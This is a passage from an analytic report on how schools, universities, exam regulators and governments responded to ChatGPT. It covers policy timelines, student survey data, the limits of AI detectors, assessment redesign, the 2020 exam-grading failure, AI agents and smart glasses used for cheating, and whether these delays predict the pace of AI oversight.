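| Country | Document | Date | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Department for Education statement on generative AI in education | 29 March 2023 | 119 |
| United States | Department of Education report on AI and the future of teaching and learning | May 2023 | 152–182 |
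| Japan | Education ministry's provisional guidelines for schools | 4 July 2023 | 216 |
| Australia | National framework for generative AI in schools | End of November 2023 | About 365 |
| China | Education ministry's guide to generative AI in schools | May 2025 | 883–913 |
| France | Education ministry's framework for using AI in education | June 2025 | 914–943 |

The documents differ too much to rank by how many days each took. England's statement came out a day after the exam boards' guidance and largely referred schools to existing rules on coursework and data protection. The American report came out quickly partly because the department had begun it before ChatGPT existed. It discusses AI in education broadly and makes recommendations to policymakers, so it is closer to a statement (stage 1) than to guidance for teachers.

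More practical American advice took longer. A White House order of 30 October 2023 gave the department a year to produce guidance, including a toolkit for education leaders (Education Week, 2023). The toolkit appeared in October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release and a few months before the median state published its own guidance.

Japan's guidelines were more specific, with examples of suitable and unsuitable uses, and treated handing in AI-written text as one's own work as improper. The ministry called them provisional, which let it publish them in July 2023 without settling every question. It issued a revised version in December 2024. France and China took more than four times as long but set firmer limits. The French framework permits classroom use by students from about age 13 and treats unauthorised use for homework as cheating. China's guide bars primary school pupils from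 using open-ended text generators on their own.

UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in May 2023 (days 152–182). Fewer than 10% had institutional policies or formal guidance on generative AI, with about 13% of universities and 7% of schools having them. Over the same months, Xiao and colleagues found policies at 26% of the world's top 500 universities. Neither sample is random, but UNESCO drew its sample from its own networks, which are less elite, so its lower figure is probably more typical of ordinary institutions.

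UNESCO published its global guidance on 7 September 2023, 281 days after ChatGPT's release. It recommended a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in the classroom and urged governments to regulate the tools. England, the United States and Japan had already published their own guidance, but UNESCO's came early enough to be useful to the many ministries that had not.

### Central and local control

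Concentrating power in one ministry did not guarantee a fast response. Japan and France both have strong national ministries, but Japan took 216 days to publish its first guidance for schools and France took more than 900. Australia's framework needed the agreement of state and federal ministers, and still came about a year and a half before France's. Centralized systems may still tend to respond faster, since they have fewer bodies to consult, and six countries are too few to rule that out.

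Local control produced both the quickest and the slowest responses. With so many districts, some were bound to act almost immediately. Los Angeles could act in December 2022 without waiting for California, which issued its first guidance in September 2023. But New York State still had no guidance in September 2026, and New York City took 1,210 days to write its own.

Central control makes more difference to how many schools a decision covers. New South Wales blocked ChatGPT in every public school in the state, and Australia's ministers could replace the blocks across several states with one agreement. An American state that wants the same reach has to pass a law, write a model policy and wait for each school board to vote. But even a national document still has to reach teachers, and a ministry's publication date is no better evidence that it has than Montana's was.

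A central decision affects many schools at once, which is a drawback when the decision is wrong. If New South Wales had kept its block, no public school in the state could have tried allowing ChatGPT on its own network. Australia had a comparison only because South Australia had declined to block it. American districts provided many more comparisons, though few recorded the results.

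## How to tell whether a response worked

Harvard issued its AI policy on day 51 and New York University followed a day later, but these dates don't show whether any student wrote an essay differently as a result. To judge a response, we need evidence of what students and markers did afterwards. Many of the figures that institutions collect provide little such evidence.

### What to test

The most important test is whether the institution can still tell who did the work it grades. It also helps to know whether students understand the rule and whether it changes their behavior. Clearer wording may be enough if students are confused by the rule, but it won't help if they understand the rule and ignore it.

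A university can test whether markers notice AI-written answers by adding some, under invented names, to a real batch of exam scripts without warning the markers. It then counts how many the markers question, and compares the marks of the AI answers they missed with those of real students. The Durham team's AI-written essays averaged a First in 2022, but they weren't submitted in a live exam, so the result didn't show whether the university's ordinary checks would have caught them.

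Counts of proven misconduct are a poor measure of whether a response worked because, as England's exam boards found, a low count can mean little cheating or little detection. Complaints are no better, since students whose cheating goes undetected have no reason to complain. OIA's *Casework note*, from the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales, reports that complaints about AI remain few and that almost all come from students who have faced a misconduct procedure.

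A university could test whether students know the rules by giving them cases like the 15 that Poudyal checked against Australian policies and marking their answers. Asking students whether the rules are clear measures their impression, not their knowledge.

### What students say they do

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has polled undergraduates about AI three times. The table combines results from *Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024), *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) and HEPI's 2026 report.

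| Survey taken | Days after ChatGPT | Students | Have used generative AI for assessed work | Have included AI text without editing it | Consider unedited AI text acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 336–365 | 1,250 | 53% | 3% | 3% |
| December 2024 | 732–762 | 1,041 | 88% | 8% | 6% |
| December 2025 | 1,097–1,127 | 1,054 | 94% | 12% | 15% |

The 94% includes permitted uses of AI, so it doesn't measure how many students cheated. The most common use was having AI explain a concept (61%), followed by summarising an article (49%), and many universities allow both. Some assignments now require students to use AI.

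Changes in HEPI's survey also account for some of the rise from 53%. HEPI recruited the first sample through UCAS, the university admissions service, and the later two through the polling company Savanta. In 2023 it defined generative AI as tools that generate text, but later it included images and other content. The list of uses that students could tick grew from six to seven and then nine, and the latest additions included using AI to search the internet. A longer list makes students more likely to tick something.

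HEPI also asked what students had ever done with AI, so a third-year who tried ChatGPT once as a first-year still counts as a user. When HEPI ran the first survey, ChatGPT was less than a year old and first-years had been at university for only a few weeks. The total would have risen over the next two years even if students had used AI no more often.

Another survey found far fewer users. *The Perfect Storm* (2026), a report by the Quality Assurance Agency, which reviews British universities, cites a poll of more than 6,500 students in which 30% did not use generative AI. HEPI's sponsor, Kortext, sells AI study tools, though that does not show the results are biased. Most students clearly use AI, but the 94% figure is less certain than the stated margin of error of about three points suggests.

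The figures for unedited text are more useful, because submitting unedited text is the use most likely to break a rule. The summary of the 2025 report says that 18% of students had put AI text directly into their work, but the body shows that these students had edited it with a digital tool. The figure for unedited text was 8%. It rose to 12% a year later, when the polling company and the answer option were the same. That rise is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size.

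In early 2024, Freeman concluded that universities had so far prevented an epidemic of AI cheating. The 3% figure fits that conclusion, but it can't show that universities were the reason, since many students had barely tried the tools. Two years later the share had quadrupled, even though universities had written many more policies. Acceptance of the practice grew even faster. In December 2024, slightly more students had submitted unedited AI text than thought it acceptable, and a year later slightly fewer had. Either universities had begun allowing it in more assignments or students had stopped thinking it was wrong.

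### Whether students know the rules

The share of students who said their university had a clear policy on AI in assessed work rose from 63% in the first survey to 80% in the second. Yet the Office for Students found in 2026 that students were frequently unclear about whether and how they could use AI in their assessments.

Both findings can be true, because a policy that tells students to follow their lecturer's instructions is clear but gives them different rules for each lecturer. HEPI's *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026) describes students who meet different expectations in different modules and worry about being accused of cheating. Staff and students told the Quality Assurance Agency about similar differences in the rules within a single degree. The agency accepts some variation as legitimate, but objects when students can't predict from one assignment to the next what their lecturers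 will allow.

Students also report that assessment has changed. In the first HEPI survey, 9% said it had changed significantly because of AI and 23% said it had changed a little. HEPI later asked whether students agreed that it had changed "a lot", and 65% did in December 2025. By then, most students on three-year degrees had started university after ChatGPT's release, so they had never taken a university assessment that predated it. They may have noticed changes from one year to the next, or heard about earlier ones from staff. Their answers are weak evidence that assessments were redesigned, and no evidence that the new ones are harder to cheat in.

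### Detection software

Software that claims to recognise AI writing offered universities a way to keep the take-home essay. It was also easy to add, because many students already submit their work through Turnitin, which has a tool for detecting AI use.

A chatbot's essay has no original to compare it with, so an AI detector can only estimate the probability that a machine wrote it. That gives an accused student almost nothing to rebut and a misconduct panel little evidence to weigh.

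Small error rates matter a lot when most students are honest. In the invented examples below, students hand in 1,000 essays and the software wrongly flags 2% of those written honestly.

| Essays written by AI | Share of these flagged | AI essays caught | AI essays missed | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of all flagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 24 | 6 | 19 | 44% |
| 120 | 80% | 96 | 24 | 18 | 16% |
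| 120 | 30% | 36 | 84 | 18 | 33% |

In the first row, nearly half of the flagged students did nothing wrong, although the software is right about 98% of honest essays. That share is lower in the second row only because more students cheat. In the third, students have learned to disguise AI text, so the software misses most of it while still accusing as many honest students. A university can't tell which row describes it without knowing how many students cheat, which is what it wanted the software to find out.

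Existing AI detection tools have a poor record. Freeman wrote in 2024 that detection software had consistently failed tests of reliability, and a year later that it often produced false positives. The Office for Students reached a similar conclusion in November 2026, and added that a university usually cannot establish conclusively whether a student followed its AI policy. The 2025 Australian guidance had already ruled out detecting AI use with certainty. Its lead author, Jason Lodge, argued in Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* that universities should redesign assessment instead of entering a technological arms race.

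In November 2023, only 1.7% of the students surveyed, about 20 people, said that someone had wrongly accused them of using prohibited AI tools. But only 3% admitted submitting unedited AI text, so there was roughly one reported wrongful accusation for every two admissions. Some students in each group may not have told the truth, and an accusation could have come from a lecturer's suspicion instead of detection software.

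Far more students fear being accused of cheating than are accused. In December 2024, 53% of students said that the risk of being accused made them less likely to use AI, and 42% said so a year later. *The Perfect Storm* describes students who add deliberate mistakes to make their writing seem human, and others who are reluctant to declare even permitted use. Several participants believed that detectors were biased against people writing in a second language, which is a perception rather than a measured error rate. International students can also face more severe consequences if they are charged with misconduct.

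Detection might still deter cheating if students believe it works, and for a while most did. Between the first two surveys, the share who thought their university could spot AI use in assessed work rose from 65% to 76%, but the share submitting unedited AI text rose too, so this confidence was not enough to prevent the increase. By 2026, students who spoke to the Office for Students were frustrated that their universities did not seem able to tell human writing from AI writing.

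### Assessments that AI can complete

In their November 2026 study, the Office for Students and Advance HE examined how far assessments still showed what students could do. They found that AI can often complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without the student demonstrating the knowledge or skills being tested. They warned that this threatens the credibility of degrees and gives students less reason to learn.

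The researchers used roundtables, workshops, interviews and an online survey. McVitty counts 91 students or student representatives among the participants. Anyone interested in AI and higher education could answer the survey, so people with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part. The study also focused on England.

These limits don't undermine the finding that AI can complete such work, since one example is enough to show that. But "frequently" is based on what participants and earlier research reported, not on a measured rate.

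*Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (Times Higher Education, 2026) gives figures for one exposed format, the remote online exam. They come from a study by the neuroscientist Phil Newton for the think tank Policy Exchange. Newton sent freedom of information requests to 120 British universities in 2024. Of these, 78% used remote online exams that counted towards students' results, and only 10% supervised all such exams online. About a third of the universities' policies for these exams did not mention generative AI, and 70% of universities planned to keep using unsupervised online exams.

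The date of an institution's AI policy can be a poor measure of whether its response worked. By mid-2023 nearly half of Britain's leading universities had an AI policy, but in 2024 most British universities still ran exams that students could take at home with a chatbot open. Many had adopted remote exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and kept them afterwards, which left them less prepared for ChatGPT. Policy Exchange published the exam data in August 2026, but they date from 2024, and some universities have since returned to in-person exams.

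### The two-lane model

A university that can't detect AI can stop trying to ban it from unsupervised work. The University of Bath has a two-lane model like Sydney's, except that it bans AI completely in the secure lane. Staff design all other assessments assuming that students will use AI.

The model rules out the worst option, forbidding AI in essays that students write at home. Nobody can enforce that ban, so it mainly disadvantages students who obey it. But open work no longer proves much about what a student can do alone, so the university has to use the secure lane to check everything a graduate must be able to do without help.

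Even with a secure exam, a student can fail the exam and still pass the module. If the exam counts for 40% of the marks and an open project for 60%, a student who scores 30 in the exam and 75 in the project gets 57 overall. That is a comfortable pass in Britain, even though the student failed the only part that showed what they knew. The university can prevent this by requiring a pass in the exam as well, and whether it does so matters more than how many of its assessments are secure.

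There is little evidence yet on how well the two-lane model works. The Office for Students and Advance HE credit it with making Bath's assessments more resilient, but give no figures. In its reviews of universities, the Quality Assurance Agency found two-lane models more often in policies and statements of intent than in established practice. Universities were paying attention to AI, which came up in more than half of the agency's reviews in 2025, compared with about one in ten in 2023.

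The case for the two-lane model is mostly logical, and it is strong for the secure lane because students without access to AI can't submit its work, however good the next AI model is. The open lane is harder to defend without evidence. Staff have to show that a project completed with AI still separates good students from weak ones, and a project that does so this year may not after the next release.

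Staff time and space will limit how much universities can use oral and in-person exams. Questioning each student in a class generally takes longer than reading their essays, and some universities struggle to find rooms for large exams. Oral exams can also disadvantage some disabled students. Lodge warns that a return to exams may confirm that students have learned without helping them learn in a way that lasts.

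### Whether slowness did harm

Policy Exchange argues that each year of delay produced graduates whose grades their universities could not fully vouch for, and left honest students competing against classmates who had used AI. One student told the Quality Assurance Agency that it was disheartening to work hard on an assignment and then hear that a friend had finished it in four minutes. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* found that nearly half of students worry that their grades don't reflect what they understand, though it argues that this gap is older than AI.

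Universities can fix an assessment, but not the grades they already awarded using the old version. A student who began a three-year degree in September 2023 had finished before England's regulator published its guidance.

Some of the evidence of harm is weaker than it looks. Policy Exchange suggests that employers have to run extra tests because they can't rely on degrees, and cites the exam that replaced law schools' own tests for aspiring solicitors in England. But the regulator introduced that exam in 2021, before ChatGPT. The share of employers who called degrees important also rose slightly, from 18% in 2022 to 20% in 2024, according to the House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring, but few graduates who had ChatGPT for most of their degree had entered the job market by then.

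Defenders of a slower, more permissive approach can point to the school systems that blocked ChatGPT in its first weeks and later lifted the block. A university that had banned AI outright would have forbidden a tool that almost all its students now use, often to understand a difficult reading. Freeman argued in 2025 that student use was inevitable and often beneficial, and that policies should not be mainly punitive. In the latest survey, 68% of students said using AI effectively was essential, but only 48% thought their teachers were helping them develop AI skills for their careers. The Office for Students still worries that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation.

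Allowing students to use AI does not by itself teach them to use it well. HEPI describes an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients alone, with feedback from lecturers, with an AI tool, or with both. Students who had both did best, while those who had only the AI tool did worst and were the most confident. HEPI gives no scores, and the result may not carry over to essays written with ChatGPT because the experiment used a specialist diagnostic tool. Still, it counts against the idea that universities helped students just by letting them use AI on their own.

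The two sides are largely arguing about different responses. Blocking a website was quick but did little to protect grades. Supervising important assessments would have protected grades without stopping anyone from using AI to study. One can therefore consistently think that the early bans were mistaken and that universities were too slow to secure their assessments. The evidence supports both views, although nobody has measured how much harm the delay did.

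Universities already hold records that could help show whether slow adaptation did harm. They could compare each student's marks in supervised and unsupervised work, year by year since before ChatGPT. If slowness did harm, the gap between the two should have widened after 2022 and stayed wide for longer where assessments were redesigned late. Higher coursework marks with steady exam marks would point to inflated grades, while falling exam marks would suggest that students were learning less. Pandemic changes to exams complicate the comparison, so researchers would need marks from several earlier years and would have to exclude exams taken at home.

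Researchers could check whether a response worked by using tests that universities do not set themselves. The solicitors' exam, for example, could show whether law graduates from universities that redesigned early do better than those from similar universities that waited. Researchers would have to allow for differences in the students each university admits.

The claim about AI skills needs a separate test, because students' confidence is a bad guide to their ability. Researchers could give graduates of permissive and restrictive courses the same professional task, let them all use AI, and count the errors they miss. If graduates of the permissive courses did clearly better, universities would have to weigh that gain against any loss in what students can do without AI. If they did no better, universities would lose the main argument for having left unsupervised assessment unchanged.

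## How to find the causes of delay

New York City's schools knew about ChatGPT within a month of its release but took more than three years to publish guidance, so very little of their delay came from not knowing about it. Splitting a delay into parts shows where the time went. Comparing how the same institutions handled other shocks gives some idea of why they took that long.

### The four parts of a delay

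The five response stages record what an institution produced, and each stage has its own four parts: noticing, deciding, designing and delivering. Noticing lasts from the capability jump until the institution knows it has a problem. Deciding lasts from then until someone with authority commits to a particular response. Designing is preparing that response, such as a page of guidance or a new syllabus, and delivering is getting it to the people who have to use it.

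Outsiders can rarely tell when noticing ends and deciding begins, so the table combines the two stages. The figures are in days, calculated from dates in earlier sections.

| Response | Noticing and deciding | Designing | Delivering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's first guidance | 688–845 | 365–522 | Unknown | 1,210 |
| AI policies in Ohio's school districts | 951 | 175 | 183 allowed | 1,309 |
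| Office for Students guidance | 1,274 | 168 | Unknown | 1,442 |

New York's figure is a range because its education department said on day 688 that it was developing guidelines, but later said it had developed them over the previous year. On either account, more than half the time had passed before drafting began, and the share was even higher in the other two cases.

The "deciding" category is partly a catch-all. It includes unpublicized research, arguments between departments and neglect, which a coder working from public documents can't tell apart.

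### Why deciding took so long

Doubt about what ChatGPT could do is a weak explanation for a delay of years, because the Durham physicists settled the question for short essays within a month. Doubt about how many students were misusing it lasted much longer. On 13 January 2026, 1,140 days after ChatGPT's release, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that he had commissioned internal work to find out how far the risk to coursework was being realised. The Education Committee's transcript, *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026), also records that teachers had raised the problem when he visited schools.

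Divided authority slowed the decision too. Bauckham told the committee that A level history and English had long written coursework partly because of the subject content, which the Department for Education controls. He had passed on his concern, particularly about those subjects. One MP worried that regulators might design a qualification around preventing cheating instead of around the best way to test the subject. Bauckham agreed that this was a danger, and it is a reasonable reason to hesitate.

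Universities often avoided a central decision by leaving it to lecturers, as more than half of the universities in Wang and colleagues' study did. This produces a policy quickly, but each lecturer then has to notice the problem, decide on a response and design it separately.

The evidence that institutions waited for their peers is weaker. Xiao and colleagues found no detectable effect of other universities' policies on whether a university issued its own. School boards in Montana and Ohio waited for wording from higher-level bodies, which is different from waiting to see what other boards do. England's exam boards acted together through JCQ, yet did not publish guidance until day 118.

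It is easier to claim that a lack of staff or money caused a delay than to show it. Ofqual told the Covid inquiry that it had 343 permanent employees in January 2025 (Ofqual, 2025), and it oversees more than 12,500 vocational qualifications as well as GCSEs and A levels. Yet Bauckham told MPs that it could carry out all its core work and that the department was paying separately for qualification reform. Money probably matters more in delivery. America's richer school districts were well ahead of poorer ones in training teachers on AI, though poorer districts also differ in other ways.

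### Why designing and delivering take years

National qualifications change slowly, and Bauckham described the steps to the committee using the example of on-screen exams. Ofqual's *Regulating on-screen assessment* (2025) had opened a twelve-week consultation on the principle in December 2025. If Ofqual went ahead, it would consult for another three months on the technical rules. Exam boards would then write new courses and submit them for accreditation, Ofqual's check that a qualification is good enough to offer. Boards nearly always need more than one attempt to pass.

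Schools would normally receive an accredited course a year before teaching it, and then teach it for two years before the exam. Bauckham expected the first exams around 2030, about four and a half years after the first consultation.

Redesigned A level coursework could take as long. If Ofqual consults in early 2027 and follows the same route, the first students would finish the new courses in about 2031. In March 2023, Ofqual had already spoken publicly about supervising coursework, but the promise of a proposal came more than three and a half years later. On these figures, the reform cycle accounts for a little over half of a possible eight-year delay, and the time spent deciding accounts for most of the rest.

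Some of this delay is deliberate. The law requires Ofqual to consult before it revises its rules, and accreditation keeps poor courses out of schools. Bauckham told MPs that no qualification could be an experiment on young people. The year in schools and the two years of teaching also give students and teachers notice of what will be assessed. Universities face a similar difficulty with students who enrolled under the old rules.

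The academic calendar also causes delay, because a change that misses the start of one school year usually has to wait for the next. England's new coursework declaration took effect in September 2026, but schools don't have to use it until the summer 2027 submissions. However, missing the start of term delays any single change by at most about a year, so the calendar can't explain a four-year delay.

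### March 2020: a decision in hours

Many of the same English institutions faced a very different kind of pressure during the Covid-19 pandemic. Oldroyd (2025) told the Covid inquiry, in *Corporate statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, that neither the department nor Ofqual had a plan for cancelling a whole exam series. On 16 March 2020, officials advised ministers to keep planning for summer exams to go ahead, but the government cancelled them two days later.

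At 11.48 am on 18 March, the Cabinet Office was still asking for wording that would avoid giving an answer on exams. By 2.35 pm, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual's chief regulator that there would be no exams. A government emergency committee approved the decision at 4 pm, and ministers announced it at about 5 pm, along with school closures from 20 March. Wales had announced its cancellation earlier that day, and Scotland and Northern Ireland followed on 19 March. Oldroyd lists France and the Netherlands among the other countries that cancelled exams around then.

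| Days after the announcement | Date in 2020 | Event in England |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 March | Government closes schools to most pupils and cancels exams |
| 13 | 31 March | Williamson directs Ofqual to set up a system of calculated grades |
| 28 | 15 April | Ofqual consults on the details |
| 65 | 22 May | Ofqual confirms how its model will work |
| 148 | 13 August | Students receive A level results |
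| 152 | 17 August | Ofqual abandons the model's grades |

The pressure shortened some parts of the response much more than others. The final decision took an afternoon, after less than two weeks of intensive planning. Designing a replacement took about two months, and delivering it took nearly three more, even though students had nothing new to learn. An institution under pressure can decide almost at once, but it still needs time to build something that works for hundreds of thousands of people.

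### How the grading algorithm failed

Teachers estimated each student's grade in each subject and ranked the students. Ofqual expected the estimates to be generous, and the government wanted grades to follow a similar pattern to previous years. So for all but small groups, Ofqual's model gave more weight to the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, than to the teachers' estimates.

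In a simplified, invented example, a school has 20 students in a subject, and its adjusted past results imply two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The model gives As to the two highest-ranked students, Bs to the next six and so on. If the teachers thought five students deserved an A, three of them get a B. An outstanding student at a school that had never had an A would probably not get one.

The model put nearly 40% of A level results below teachers' estimates, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. It relied on teachers' grades for small groups, which helped private schools. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, pointed out in the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) that the model still gave private schools less of an advantage than teachers' grades alone would have.

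Taylor also explained why a model that looked fair nationally could seem indefensible to a student. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 will normally miss it in the exam. The model had to give a similar number of students lower grades without an exam, so they lost an A they had never had a chance to earn. Taylor said the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept this.

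People had warned the government in time to act. Jon Coles, a former senior official who ran a group of schools, wrote to the department on 24 June and met Williamson on 15 July. On 31 July, Tim Oates of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment estimated that the model would disadvantage between 400 and 4,000 high-performing students, depending on the version. Officials left the problem to the appeals process. According to Tes, Coles later told the Covid inquiry that Williamson had said it was too late to do anything, but Williamson did not recall saying so.

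Scotland abandoned its standardised grades on 11 August, two days before England's A level results. England still issued the model's grades, then replaced them with the teachers' estimates within a week. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that all four UK nations had used statistical models and had to reissue grades. Moving with their peers did not protect them from a shared mistake.

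Haste was only part of the cause. The statistics regulator's review attributes some of the lack of outside challenge to tight timescales. But the Royal Statistical Society had offered help on 9 April, and Ofqual could not agree terms with it because of confidentiality concerns, according to *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, a letter from the chair of the education committee (Halfon, 2020). Halfon also criticised Ofqual for not running a meaningful trial once it had the teachers' grades.

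In *Exam results 2020*, a Cabinet Office note written a week after the reversal, MacNamara (2020) traces the trouble to the early decision to put preventing grade inflation first. Nobody had properly tested that aim, and MacNamara says officials could have corrected many of the model's known faults before results day. The rushed decision in March did harm mainly because the government then treated it as settled. The seven weeks between Coles's letter and the results were enough time to reconsider the policy, though perhaps not to build a better model.

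In January 2021 the government cancelled that summer's exams too. FE News reported that people interviewed for a study of the pandemic response thought the government's worst failure was not making contingency plans in the summer and autumn of 2020, when another cancellation was already plausible. Ministers did change the grading method, promising to trust teachers instead of algorithms.

### What was different about ChatGPT

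In March 2020, institutions had to act. Exams were due to begin in less than two months, boards were about to send out the papers, and about a million students would have had to travel to exam halls during an epidemic. ChatGPT created no such deadline. Students handed in coursework every spring and received grades every August, and the grades looked normal whether or not a chatbot had written the essays.

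The pandemic also changed who made the decisions. The prime minister and his emergency committee took over a question that regulators and officials would normally handle, and Williamson invoked a rarely used power to direct Ofqual. So we can't tell from the comparison whether the deadline or the extra authority made the response fast.

Australia's case comes closer to isolating the effect of a deadline, although the regulator, TEQSA, also threatened action. When TEQSA gave universities 30 days to submit action plans, all of them complied, even though neither the technology nor their budgets had suddenly changed. A lack of deadlines therefore looks like a major cause of slow decisions.

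The pandemic also shows that England could remove coursework faster than its reform cycle suggests. In autumn 2020, Ofqual offered extra exams to students who were unhappy with their summer grades. After a consultation that opened in May, it decided to base the autumn grades on exams alone in every subject except art and design, Camden reported that summer in *GCSE and A-level autumn series grades to be based only on exams*. The proposal had the support of 46% of respondents, while 39% disagreed, partly because students would lose credit for work they had already done.

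Those exams were optional and temporary, so permanently removing coursework from A level history would need more care. But a four-year wait for redesigned courses doesn't rule out a quicker interim measure. Ofqual would have to decide that the risk to grades had become worse than the unfairness of changing the rules.

### AI agents that take online courses

ChatGPT could write an answer, but a student still had to open the course website and paste it in. AI agents can do those steps too. In July 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser for the user. That October, Perplexity's chief executive replied "Absolutely don't do this" to a widely shared video of Comet working through an online course.

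Teachers' organisations reacted within months. Also in October, the Modern Language Association, which represents American scholars of language and literature, called for educators to have control over agents in their courses. That autumn, Instructure, which makes the widely used course platform Canvas, said it couldn't completely block agents. An agent can work in the student's own browser and use the student's login, so its activity on the platform may look much like the student's.

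These dates measure how quickly people spoke up, and there is no comparable set of dates for what universities did. The second reaction is also harder to define, because a rule against unauthorised AI already covers an agent. Sydney's plan for some in-person assessment in every online programme would stop an agent from earning a whole degree, but the university had chosen the policy for AI in general. A coder who measured from July 2025 could mistake the end of Sydney's slow response to ChatGPT for a quick response to agents.

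In England, the Office for Students published its guidance 490 days after Comet's release. The guidance favours supervised assessment, which would also help against agents, but it began as a response to a much older problem. The evidence on agents therefore supports the conclusion that people warned about them quickly and that universities that had already moved towards supervised work had less left to do, but it doesn't show that universities in general had become faster.

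### Smart glasses and Ofqual

Smart glasses threaten the supervised exam, the usual remedy for AI-written coursework. A camera in the frame can capture a question, and AI can return the answer through a speaker or a display in the lens. The Australian academic Ken Purnell warned about them on 12 April 2026 in CQUniversity's *Smart glasses make students better cheats*. Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, gave his warning 53 days later, on 4 June, saying that Ofqual had to "move really fast" (Kenney, 2026, *Ofqual must move 'really fast' on smart tech cheating, says chief regulator*).

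By September, the University of Auckland had already disciplined a student for taking AI glasses into a test that prohibited smart devices, according to Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026). Nobody knows how common this is. CQUniversity's *Unis are going back to in-person exams* notes that invigilators find the glasses hard to detect and that Australia has no robust data on cheating with smart devices.

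In a letter on 18 November, Ofqual told the exam boards to make sure that schools' exam staff, including invigilators where appropriate, were trained to spot and deal with wearable technology in time for the summer 2027 exams. Ofqual also promised proposals on coursework and asked the boards to reply before 30 November. On that day, Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) reported on how they were responding.

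| Step | AI in coursework | Smart glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's chief regulator speaks publicly | March 2023 | 4 June 2026 |
| Ofqual writes to the boards demanding action | 2 March 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Days between the two | 1,070–1,097 | 167 |
| Staff training or materials | Published by 30 April 2025 | Due by summer 2027 |

Ofqual moved from a public statement to a formal demand more than six times as fast. If the boards meet the deadline, training will also follow the first warning within about a year. For coursework, JCQ's training materials may have come as long as two years after Ofqual's first statement, although the boards published them without waiting for a letter.

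Ofqual was probably no faster to notice smart glasses than it had been to notice ChatGPT. Meta began selling glasses with a display in the lens in the United States on 30 September 2025, 247 days before Bauckham's warning. Ofqual had spoken about ChatGPT within 118 days of its release. The start date for the glasses is debatable. They cost $799 and were initially sold only in America, so they were hardly a capability jump for a typical English exam hall, and cheaper models with cameras and speakers had existed for years.

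Ofqual also had an easier task this time. Schools already banned smart devices from exam halls, so nobody had to write a new rule or change a syllabus. Phones and other devices had been the most common form of exam cheating every summer since 2018, according to the IET's *Smart glasses and AI pose growing threat to exam integrity, says Ofqual*. The March 2026 letter had already told boards to deal with them, and the more specific demand came 261 days after that letter.

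Training may not be enough. If the glasses look like ordinary ones, a trained invigilator may have to inspect every pair, and many students need glasses to read the exam paper. The deadline therefore measures how long it takes to deliver training, and a method that reliably keeps the glasses out could take longer.

### Separating the causes

Ofqual may have acted quickly on smart glasses because it learned from ChatGPT, but a change of leadership would explain its speed equally well. Bauckham became chief regulator in January 2024, so a different person was in charge when Ofqual first responded to AI in coursework. He told MPs that he had inherited a backlog of enforcement cases and made clearing it a priority. Two shocks at one regulator are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

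The pandemic comparison has a similar weakness. Covid-19 differed from ChatGPT in its danger, visibility, the deadline it imposed and the power of the people who responded. Researchers can't estimate the separate effect of each difference from one cancelled exam season. Counting the four UK nations as four cases adds little because their governments were talking to one another throughout.

A better test would compare similar institutions that differ in one suspected cause. To test the effect of money, researchers could follow school districts just above and just below the cutoff for a training grant. To test the effect of deadlines, they could compare districts in states that require an AI policy by a fixed date with districts in states that only recommend one. They could start with Ohio's neighbours, but they would need to record when each board began its work as well as when it voted.

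## How to judge whether education's delays predict those of AI oversight

On 30 March 2023, two days after England's exam boards released their first guidance on AI, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Both responses came about four months after ChatGPT's release and applied existing rules. New rules took more than ten times as long in both fields. Ohio gave its school districts until day 1,309 to adopt an AI policy, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose AI models until day 1,341. These similar delays could easily be a coincidence, so a forecast about AI oversight needs some basis for thinking that schools and AI regulators are slow for the same reasons.

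### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. After ChatGPT, education bodies issued statements and guidance within months at best, but took years to make new rules, deliver them and redesign assessment.
2. The bodies that oversee AI developers face the same causes of delay, such as missing deadlines, divided authority, long consultations and slow delivery.
3. A larger capability jump will not remove those causes.
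4. So AI oversight will lag behind a future jump by a similar amount.

In this argument, education serves as a reference class, a set of past cases used to forecast a new one. Even if all three premises are true, they only make the conclusion more likely.

The facts about education are the safest part, but they don't give a single delay to apply to AI oversight. Reaction times ran from 34 days for New York's confirmed block to more than 1,461 days for A level coursework. Depending on which we used, we would expect AI overseers to respond in about a month or to take at least four years. A forecast that oversight will lag by "a similar amount" therefore needs to specify which stage of the response it means.

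It also needs a start date. ChatGPT was clearly a capability jump for anyone who graded essays, but much less of one for a body worried about cyberattacks. For that body, a better start date is April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls that model's hacking abilities unprecedented. An overseer that did little in 2023 may have been slow, or it may have judged correctly that ChatGPT wasn't very dangerous.

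### Why oversight could be faster

Delivery in education took years partly because thousands of school districts and their teachers had to change what they did. A rule for the most capable AI models has to reach only a few companies. In comments on a proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five and suggests that, with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

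The number of firms to oversee stays small only while the regulator oversees just the leading developers. The EU also has rules for firms that build or use AI in high-risk settings such as hiring, and enforcing those rules is much more like reaching the school districts.

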